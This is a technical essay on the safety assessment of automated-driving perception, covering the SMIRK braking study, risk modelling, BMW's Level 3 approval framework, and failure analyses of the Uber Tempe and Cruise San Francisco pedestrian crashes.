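SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its code and data and a complete safety case for its learned component. They restricted the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

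When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Every check has to pass before the car brakes, so the network influences the two hazards differently. If it misses a pedestrian, only the driver can still brake. If it reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes only if the radar has found an object on a collision course and the safety cage accepts the image. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake. They rated "ghost braking" as somewhat less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

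The requirements set a much stricter limit for false detections than for misses because one missed image delays braking by only a tenth of a second, while one false detection can trigger full braking. An independent team tested the component on about 158,000 simulated images within 80 metres.

| Requirement | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
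| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows are percentages of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so they don't add up to 100 percent. The component also placed every pedestrian within 13 centimetres of the true position, where 50 would have been enough.

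Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The requirement is that 99 percent of sequences have no more than one miss, so 1 percent may fail. The results table uses a limit of 3 percent instead, and the complete component passes only with that limit.

The safety cage trades one hazard for the other. Within 80 metres, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972, both by a factor of about 14. All the additional misses happened within 50 metres, where the car has the least room to stop. Of these, 92 percent involved one of the three simulated people in the test, a male construction worker, and construction workers are more likely than most people to be standing in the road. The cage probably rejected him because his outfit was unlike the casual and business clothes in the training data.

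Some frame-level errors wouldn't cause a hazard. A detection counts as false if the network's box overlaps too little with the box around the real person. Most of the remaining false detections were inaccurate boxes around distant children, and braking for a child is correct.

### Errors that come in clusters

The requirement for five-image sequences exists because misses in successive images are more dangerous than isolated ones, as the analysis of a stopped car showed. SMIRK's results show that estimating the risk of such sequences from the miss rate for single images can be very inaccurate.

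The network alone missed the pedestrian in about 0.14 percent of images within 80 metres. Two or more misses occurred in about one in 760 five-image sequences, about 70 times the rate of roughly one in 50,000 expected if every image were an independent trial.

In two images taken a tenth of a second apart, a pedestrian has the same clothes and nearly the same size and background, so whatever made the network miss the person in the first image is usually still there in the second. For example, the network missed 16 percent of pedestrians who touched the edge of the image. Someone walking into view stays at the edge for several images, so the misses come in a row.

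A model's chance of missing several images in a row depends heavily on whether the misses share a cause. If a model misses 1 percent of images independently, it misses five in a row once in ten billion attempts. If the same cause always spoils all five, it does so once in 100. The actual rate is somewhere in between, and a test on shuffled single images can't determine where. A team has to count sequences of misses directly. It should also measure its evidence in approaches rather than images, because forty images of one pedestrian are closer to one test than to forty.

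In SMIRK, later decisions also depend on earlier ones, because once the safety cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it regardless of later images. A single wrong rejection can therefore suppress braking for the car's whole approach to a pedestrian, so the cage has a great deal of influence over whether SMIRK misses them.

The tests of the complete system went better. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, the car always started to brake at the first opportunity, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car hit the person at 3 m/s instead of 11 m/s in one, and barely slowed from 16 m/s in the other. These collisions had nothing to do with the model's error rate. The car also ignored all the cubes, cones and other shapes that the team placed in its path.

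SMIRK also reacted correctly in slightly altered repeats of the scenarios, but even 50 correct reactions out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent. The simulator limits the evidence further, because all its pedestrians have the same radar signature and nothing appears beside the road unless a developer puts it there. SMIRK's figures are therefore no basis for predicting how often the system would brake for a shadow or a road sign on a real road.

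### How harmless traffic hides failures

A perception system can fail on an empty road without consequences. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel built a mathematical model of this effect in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022). The car in their model switches at random between normal driving and hazardous situations. It may recognise a hazard immediately, recognise it late or overlook it until it disappears, and each outcome has some probability of leading to an accident.

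The traffic data come from drone recordings of German motorways, restricted to speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. Popov and colleagues counted a situation as hazardous when a collision could follow within five seconds if the car in front braked or the car behind accelerated moderately. On average, hazards lasted about four seconds and began 18 seconds after the previous one ended. They took the typical length of perception errors from tests of a laser-scanner detector on a public data set.

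They then calculated the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, or more than a million kilometres. The two middle columns below follow from their figures.

| Chance of overlooking a hazard | Overlooked hazards per hour | Accidents per hour | Accident within 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 in a million | Almost 2% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9 in a million | 8% |

Popov and colleagues take one severe accident per 100,000 hours, or 10 per million hours, as the level of a human driver. Both rows meet this level, although in the second the perception system misses a hazard every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the accident rate allowed for the car. A component can therefore fail far more often than the whole car is allowed to have accidents.

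Harmless traffic explains only a small part of this gap. By Popov and colleagues' definition, the car is in a hazardous situation about a fifth of the time, so about four out of five randomly timed failures would occur when there is no hazard. Most of the reduction comes from the assumption that only about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 ends in an accident. They varied this probability a little but had no data to measure it. If it were one in 100, the accident rate in the first row would be 20 times the human level.

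The model's design also explains why it made no visible difference whether the car overlooked a hazard for 0.8 or 3.2 seconds. The calculated chance of an accident doesn't depend on this delay, although on a real road two seconds without braking can decide whether a car stops in time.

The finding about the car's response to hazards it has recognised is more robust. With a hazard about every 20 seconds, the car has to respond well over a million times in 9,100 hours. If one response in a million ends in an accident, the chance of at least one accident exceeds 80 percent. This follows almost directly from the number of hazards, so a component that has to act in every hazard needs an extremely low failure rate. However, many of the counted hazards are situations that human drivers would consider ordinary close following, so a stricter definition would relax the requirement.

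The model also assumes that the car encounters the same hazards as human drivers, that rates stay constant and that the hazards the car overlooks resemble those it detects. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the overlooked hazards may be of a different kind. As in the fog problem, situations that are hard to perceive may also lead to more severe accidents.

### BMW's limit for acceptable risk

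BMW had to produce such numbers for a car it sold. In a Level 3 system, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over when asked. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), Personal Pilot L3, which worked in motorway traffic jams, would let drivers in Germany do this at up to 60 km/h. In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop the system from the revised 7 Series that spring because the technology was expensive and usable in few situations. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* also mentions the technology's limited benefit to customers.

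*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail the method behind the approval of BMW's Level 3 system, from the first hazard list to the monitoring of customers' cars. Werling and colleagues chose their examples for clarity and warn that the values in particular are not realistic. They don't publish the real risk limit, the test results or the final estimate, so an outsider can check the reasoning but not whether the car passed.

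The change from Level 2 to Level 3 mainly affects the last factor in the hazard rate. In a Level 2 lane-keeping system, a simple limit on steering force rules out sudden swerves, and an attentive driver can correct the slow drift that remains. Werling and colleagues write that one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours could then be acceptable, and a carmaker can demonstrate that rate by test driving. At Level 3, the driver may be watching a film, and then almost every failure goes uncorrected unless the car corrects it.

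BMW's criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that the car must cause fewer injuries on average with the system on than human drivers would in the same conditions. The framework applies this separately to three levels: any injury, severe or fatal injury, and fatal injury. It also adds a safety margin. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is

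150 ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 0.15 in a million per hour

before the margin. The comparison has to be fair for this to mean anything. BMW leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, so the human figure should leave them out as well. The conditions matter too. People rarely die in slow traffic jams, so a system restricted to them faces a stricter limit than one for all motorway driving.

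A positive balance is also only an average. A car could prevent many rear-end collisions but hit a pedestrian whom any human would have seen, and it would still meet the criterion if the totals were low enough.

### Three sources of risk

BMW divides the accepted risk among hazard scenarios, such as a car blocking part of the lane. It treats hardware faults, software faults and performance limits differently, and doesn't give each a numerical share of the risk.

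| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware faults | Fault trees with known component failure rates, at the higher ASILs | A failure rate to compare with the limit for the ASIL |
| Software faults | The development and test methods that ISO 26262 requires for the ASIL | No number |
| Performance limits, including a learned model's errors | Measurements, statistical models and simulation | Injuries per hour to compare with human drivers |

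Werling and colleagues do not estimate the probability of software faults because, as with the US military index, there is no broadly accepted way to measure it. The framework assumes that following the standard makes such faults rare enough. That may be right, but the comparison with human drivers leaves these faults out, and one serious bug could erase the system's entire safety advantage.

For each scenario, the risk is another product of probabilities:

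injury rate = rate of the scenario × chance of hazardous behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of injury

The team first assumes that the car never reacts correctly. Two of the examples show what happens next.

| | Tree falls in front of the car | Stopped vehicle blocks part of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the scenario | 6 in a billion hours | Once in 50 hours |
| Collision if the car doesn't react | Certain | Certain |
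| Chance of injury in the collision | 1 in 10, severe or worse | 1 in 10, fatal |
| Injury rate without any reaction | 0.6 in a billion hours | 2 in 1,000 hours |
| Decision | Accept the risk | Require the car to react |

The tree accounts for less than half a percent of the budget for severe injuries, so BMW would do nothing about it. In the second scenario, Werling and colleagues allow one death per billion hours, a tenth of the human total, so the car may fail in only one of two million encounters. The rating is only ASIL B because the situation is fairly rare. A team that looked only at the ASIL could easily underestimate how reliable perception has to be.

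If the team cannot achieve the required reliability, a third option is to change the product, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes.

### Three sensors and what they share

Nobody can stage two million encounters with a stopped car on a test track, so BMW relies on redundancy. In a simplified version of its design, a radar, a camera and a lidar each signal whether to brake, and the car brakes if at least two signal that it should. An error in one sensor alone then can't cause a missed or false emergency stop.

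This also reduces the testing. Suppose the team stages 1,000 encounters and the sensors miss zero, one and two of them. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure rate as

(failures + 1) ÷ (tests + 2)

so that a sensor without failures doesn't count as perfect. The estimates are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them fail together in

0.001 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.003 + 0.002 × 0.003 ≈ 0.000011

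or about one encounter in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, the team would need about 100 times as many encounters. To reach one in two million, each sensor would need roughly 2,450 encounters without a miss.

These estimates are averages over the failure rates consistent with the data, not upper limits. Using a 95 percent upper limit for every sensor would make the result almost six times as high.

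The assumption that sensors fail independently is a bigger concern. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition, such as dense spray, that blinds two sensors at once. This alone would make the car fail about ten times as often as calculated. A test with 1,000 encounters would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a case. Redundancy is attractive because it requires few tests, but so few tests cannot show that the sensors are independent.

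BMW's channels use different physical principles, and in the example each is trained on its own data. But Werling and colleagues report that both radar and lidar sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background. Perception can also be linked to the consequences of a crash. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. Trucks can be harder to track than cars, and colliding with one can cause worse injuries.

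The framework represents such links in a Bayesian network, and engineers find them by varying several conditions in planned experiments. Werling and colleagues compare two plans using artificial data about the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped car. When they changed one condition at a time, the results of 100 tests suggested that the car's angle didn't matter, because they had varied the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. When they tested all combinations of conditions, they found the angle's effect with only 96 tests.

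Analysts can estimate a dependence statistically only if someone has identified, or at least recorded, the condition behind it. The network omits common causes that no expert lists, which makes the calculated risk too low.

Redundancy doesn't reduce the development work for each channel either. A sensor with a known miss rate can't satisfy the requirement alone, so ASIL decomposition doesn't apply and all three channels keep ASIL B.

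### What simulation adds to test driving

Once the network is complete, a computer draws random values for variables such as speed, detection distance and the blocking vehicle, then calculates whether the car crashes and how badly. In the example, 100,000 runs give a rate of 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, about seven times the limit for all scenarios combined.

The team then looks for the factor that contributes most, which in this case is the car's own speed. Higher speed shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. A lower top speed would make the product much less useful. In the fleet data, however, vehicles usually stop between lanes when the neighbouring lane is congested, so the car only needs to limit its speed relative to the traffic beside it. According to Werling and colleagues, a suitable limit brings the risk back within the budget. The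 limit reduces the harm that sensor errors can do without improving the sensors themselves.

Test driving alone could hardly have guided such a decision. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of severe or fatal injuries is below 0.15 per million hours, a carmaker needs about 20 million hours of driving without such an injury. A thousand cars driving day and night would take more than two years. To show that the rate of deaths is below 10 per billion hours, the same cars would need 34 years without a death. The driving would also have to be in traffic jams, and a software update could mean starting again.

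Simulation can replace much of this driving because it combines measurements that are each feasible to collect. BMW's fleet provides data on how often situations occur, test tracks provide data on how the sensors perform in rare ones, and accident research provides data on injuries. Engineers can also replay recorded sensor data through new software, so an update doesn't always require new test drives.

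But more runs only make the estimate more precise under the same assumptions. The margin of about 20 percent on the estimate of 1.1 reflects only the limited number of random draws. If the assumed miss rate is too low or two sensors share an unknown weakness, more runs will not remove the error. The simulation also omits any hazard that is missing from the list.

Some of the evidence must therefore be collected after the car is on sale. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to examine every automatic emergency stop in the fleet and can switch the system off on stretches of road where such stops cluster. They report that Personal Pilot L3 was operating within expectations, but do not give the number of hours, stops or crashes. Even a perfect record would at first provide little evidence about the risk of death. After a million hours in traffic jams, a car as dangerous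 as the human drivers in the example would have a 99 percent chance of having killed nobody.

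## Two automated-vehicle crashes traced from the harm to the software's output

Crash-free driving provides little evidence about rare failures, but after a single crash, investigators can often trace how one wrong output got past every safeguard. They traced two crashes that injured or killed pedestrians, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. They found no broken part or programming bug that contributed to either crash. Both crashes are therefore a good test of whether engineers could have written the relevant FMEA row beforehand.

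### Tempe: six seconds of changing classifications

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a record of the software's output.

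| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the neighbouring lane |
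| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. This error alone need not have been fatal. The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It then usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction accounted for her crossing the road.

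Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software didn't account for pedestrians intending to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their measured movement, and only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, it detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

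Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, reaching the maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. By a rough calculation, braking immediately under this limit would still have led to an impact at about 56 km/h, compared with about 37 km/h under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash.

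### How the model's influence grew

Failing to recognize a pedestrian at this speed can kill them, whatever other systems the car has, so severity stayed at the top of the scale throughout. But several design choices removed safeguards that could have corrected a wrong classification or reduced its effect.

| Design choice | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Discard earlier positions when the class changes | The evidence that she was moving steadily across the road |
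| Hold back hard braking for one second | Most of the time left after the software recognised the danger |
| Don't brake hard if the collision is unavoidable | The chance of a slower impact |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | A separate system that could detect her and brake |
| Use one operator instead of two | A second person watching the road |

Uber had practical reasons for several of these choices. It delayed braking because it was worried about false alarms. That worry may have seemed justified, since in 25 of its test cars' 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. It switched off Volvo's system because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. With one operator per car, it could run more cars.

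All these choices relied on the same safeguard, the remaining operator. NTSB found that she was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

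Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17. Suppose the system therefore fails to prevent 15 percent of such collisions, and an attentive operator fails to prevent 10 percent (an invented figure). If the two fail independently, a missed pedestrian leads to a collision in 1.5 percent of cases. Without Volvo's system, the figure is 10 percent, and if the operator is also watching a video, it is close to 100. The model's influence grows more than sixtyfold, although its error rate and the severity of the harm stay the same. The real figures would differ because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the 20 variations weren't a random sample of crossings.

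On the US military scale, the loss of working safeguards could move the software from control category 2 to category 1, but the criticality index would be 1 in both cases.

### The row for Tempe

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Predict the path of anyone who may enter the car's lane |
| Failure mode | Predicts that a crossing pedestrian will stay still or follow the neighbouring lane |
| Cause | The class keeps changing, and each change deletes the earlier positions |
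| Local effect | The planner receives no warning of a conflict until it is too late to stop |
| Vehicle effect | The car brakes late or not at all and hits the pedestrian |
| Existing control | An operator watches the road |
| Severity | 10 |

Analysts could have written this row before the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians. The software deleted earlier positions by design, so anyone who knew the software could have asked what would happen if the class kept changing.

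Both teams could still have left the row out. Perception engineers might have listed "class changes repeatedly" as a minor fault, since each wrong label lasted only a moment, and prediction engineers might have assumed the labels they received were stable. The teams could also have missed the problem if the function column had read only "predict pedestrians at crosswalks", because the software would then have been doing what the worksheet required.

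The existing control deserved a poor score because its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and a person needs at least a second to react. The team could have worked this out from the design alone. Operators' attention was harder to assess, but Uber's infrequent checks of in-car video had identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. With more systematic checks, Uber could have estimated how often operators looked away.

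Someone also had to be responsible for the analysis, but Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Moderate braking of about 2.5 m/s² would have been enough to stop the car in time. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which change mattered most.

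### San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise (2024) published a partly blacked-out technical analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis traces the dragging through the following steps:

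1. The taxi detected a collision and estimated its location from the objects it had been tracking just before.
2. The woman was low and close to the bumper, where the lidar could see only her raised leg. The software concluded that she was beside the taxi and classed the collision as a side impact.
3. For a side impact, the software chose to stop in the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have chosen an emergency stop.
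4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong category, so the software didn't accept the position and drove on.
5. The woman's body made a wheel slip. The software registered a problem with the vehicle's motion, though not a person, and stopped the taxi.

In this crash, the software's wrong output was the location of the impact. The object's changing classification, which had been crucial in Tempe, made no difference to the vehicle's second movement, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

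Cruise had designed the pullover to reduce risk by taking the car out of traffic. The industry calls the result a minimal risk condition, but Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Koopman also suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly.

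A taxi that stays in its lane may delay traffic or be hit from behind, but pulling over can kill a person underneath it. A death is so much worse that, under the trade-off rule for confidence thresholds, the taxi should move only if it is almost certain that nobody is underneath. At the time, one of the taxi's cameras had the woman's legs in view.

The impact location had so much influence because no person had to approve the movement. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. If it had waited for them, the same error might have caused only a delay.

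| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Locate anyone the car has hit before it moves again |
| Failure mode | Reports a side impact when the person is in front of or under the car |
| Cause | The lidar can't see a person lying close to the bumper |
| Local effect | The planner chooses to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
| Vehicle effect | The car drags the person |
| Existing control | Wheel-slip detection, which works only after the car has moved |
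| Severity | 10 |

An analyst could have written the row without predicting the whole crash, which Cruise employees later described as "unrealistic" to plan for. Few analysts would have imagined a second car, the Nissan, throwing a pedestrian over from the next lane, but any frontal collision can leave a pedestrian under the car, and the lidar's mounting position determines its blind area. The software distinguished only four impact locations, so a team could have listed every possible confusion between them and checked what the taxi would do after each one.

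However, writing the row might not have been enough. The crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving, so a team could have scored occurrence at 1. Under Action Priority, that score makes the row Low, even with a severity of 10. It would be better to score how often the software would make this error once a person is under the car. That rate could be high, because every car in the fleet has the blind area that causes the error.

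Cruise's recall that November supports this reading. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that all of them have the defect. NHTSA quotes the company's description of the trigger, a collision "with a pedestrian positioned low on the ground in the path". The description mentions no other vehicle, so it nearly matches the general row that analysts could have written earlier. The filing links the collision detection software to the unwanted pullover and to a higher risk of injury, but the cause field in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* contains only "NR".

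### A danger outside the taxi's lane

A different omission contributed to the first impact. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the taxi's own path. It had no function for reacting to a likely crash in the next lane, although none of its outputs was wrong in the usual sense. An FMEA covers only the functions its analysts list, so it would miss this omission unless they had listed that function.

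Judging by the figures in the analysis, the taxi would probably have avoided the woman if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent concluded that it might not have. At the time of that collision, the taxi was travelling at 28 km/h, about 23 metres from where it later hit her. If it had braked at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay, it would have stopped in less than 13 metres. Koopman also argues that the taxi had time to stop. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing, because at night people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard.

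### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Kou and colleagues adapted for end-to-end driving models, suits such cases because it doesn't start from failures. It starts from the harm and asks which commands could lead to it, even if every component works as designed. The method has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, such as a car moving while someone is under it.
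2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. For Tempe, this would include Uber's managers, the operator, the driving software, Volvo's emergency braking and the brakes.
3. It goes through the commands and asks in which situations each would be unsafe.
4. It works out how each unsafe command could arise, for instance from a wrong picture of the road, missing feedback or a rule that doesn't fit the situation.

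The third step would produce entries like these for the two crashes:

| Problem with the command | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car doesn't brake hard for a pedestrian in its path | The taxi doesn't brake when a car hits a pedestrian in the next lane |
| Given in the wrong situation | The car plans to steer towards the side the pedestrian is walking to | The taxi pulls over with a person underneath |
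| Too early or too late | The car waits a second before it may brake hard | The taxi moves before a remote assistant can check |
| Too short or too long | No clear example | The taxi holds its stop for only a twentieth of a second |

In the Tempe case, STPA and FMEA differ most in how they treat the braking delay. The delay worked as Uber had specified, so an engineer looking for departures from the specification would find nothing wrong. In STPA, analysts ask whether each braking command could come too late. An FMEA team could find the same problem with the failure mode "delayed function", but only if it described the function as braking in time to avoid a collision.

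The methods also treat the operator differently. An FMEA worksheet would probably list the operator as a control and score it. In STPA, the operator is a controller who needs feedback, so the team would ask how she would learn that the software had recognised an emergency. She wouldn't, because the car gave no alert when the one-second delay began. The team would ask the same about her supervisors, who rarely reviewed the in-car video. Volvo's disabled system would also appear in the STPA diagram, whereas a worksheet of installed and active functions might leave it out.

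FMEA has an advantage inside the software because going through the perception outputs one by one leads directly to an object class that keeps changing. An STPA team would reach that problem only in the fourth step, and only if it examined how the software predicted paths. If the team's diagram had a single box for "driving software", it might stop at the finding that "the software has a wrong picture of the road".

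STPA also has no built-in way to rank hazards. It would list both failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking hard for nothing, the two errors Uber had to trade off when it introduced the delay. To decide whether a one-second delay was justified, the team would need to know how often each error happened and how much harm it did, and STPA doesn't provide those numbers.

There is little evidence on which method works better for learned systems. Kou and colleagues rated their own version favourably, but they didn't base that rating on a trial. A fair trial would have separate teams analyse the same system and count the serious hazards each team found, the hours it needed and the false leads it produced. Until someone runs one, it makes sense to use STPA to find unsafe commands and FMEA to list the wrong outputs that could cause them.

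### When each failure looks tolerable

Analysts usually fill in each row of an FMEA as if everything outside that row works. Under that assumption, each problem in the Tempe crash would have looked manageable, because an attentive operator would brake if the software misjudged a pedestrian's path, and the software would brake if the operator looked away. The woman died because both failed at once while Volvo's system was switched off.

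Adding rows for combinations soon becomes impractical, because even five safeguards can fail in 26 combinations of two or more. A team can shorten the list by looking for dependencies between safeguards. For example, delaying the braking and disabling the Volvo system both meant relying on the operator.

The operator's attention also depended on the software. NTSB cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails. As software errors become rarer, the operator becomes less likely to catch those that remain. A team that scores software errors and operator monitoring in separate rows would miss this link, which works much like a common cause.

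STPA handles such links better because it puts the operator and the software in the same diagram. But it too can miss combinations of errors. The San Francisco dragging required both a wrong impact location and a map error. A team that found the first error might have stopped there, since it already explained why the taxi would try to pull over.

### Hindsight and two cases

Writing the right row in the failure analysis is easy once the outcome is known. Before the crash, that row would have been one of perhaps hundreds, many with a severity of 10, and the team would have had to recognise it as urgent. A fairer test would give analysts the design documents of a system whose crash they have never heard of, so it could not use the Tempe or San Francisco crashes, which are now too well known.

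The two crashes are also an unusual sample. Both involved pedestrians in American cities, and both became public because the harm was severe. Similar errors that a safeguard catches usually lead to no public investigation, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often FMEA prevents a crash or how often misclassification leads to one.

The evidence also has gaps. NTSB is independent, but the simulations of how other software would have performed came from Volvo and Uber. For the San Francisco crash, Exponent relied on information from Cruise, and its scope excluded a review of the company's overall safety systems. The law firm that wrote the accompanying legal report had both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients (Smith, 2024). Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

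Exponent reviewed Cruise's justification for where its cars may pull over, but the published version leaves out the details, so outsiders can't tell whether Cruise's engineers never considered a person under the car or considered it and judged it too unlikely. The difference matters for failure analysis because in the first case they needed a better way to find hazards, and in the second, a better way to rate them.
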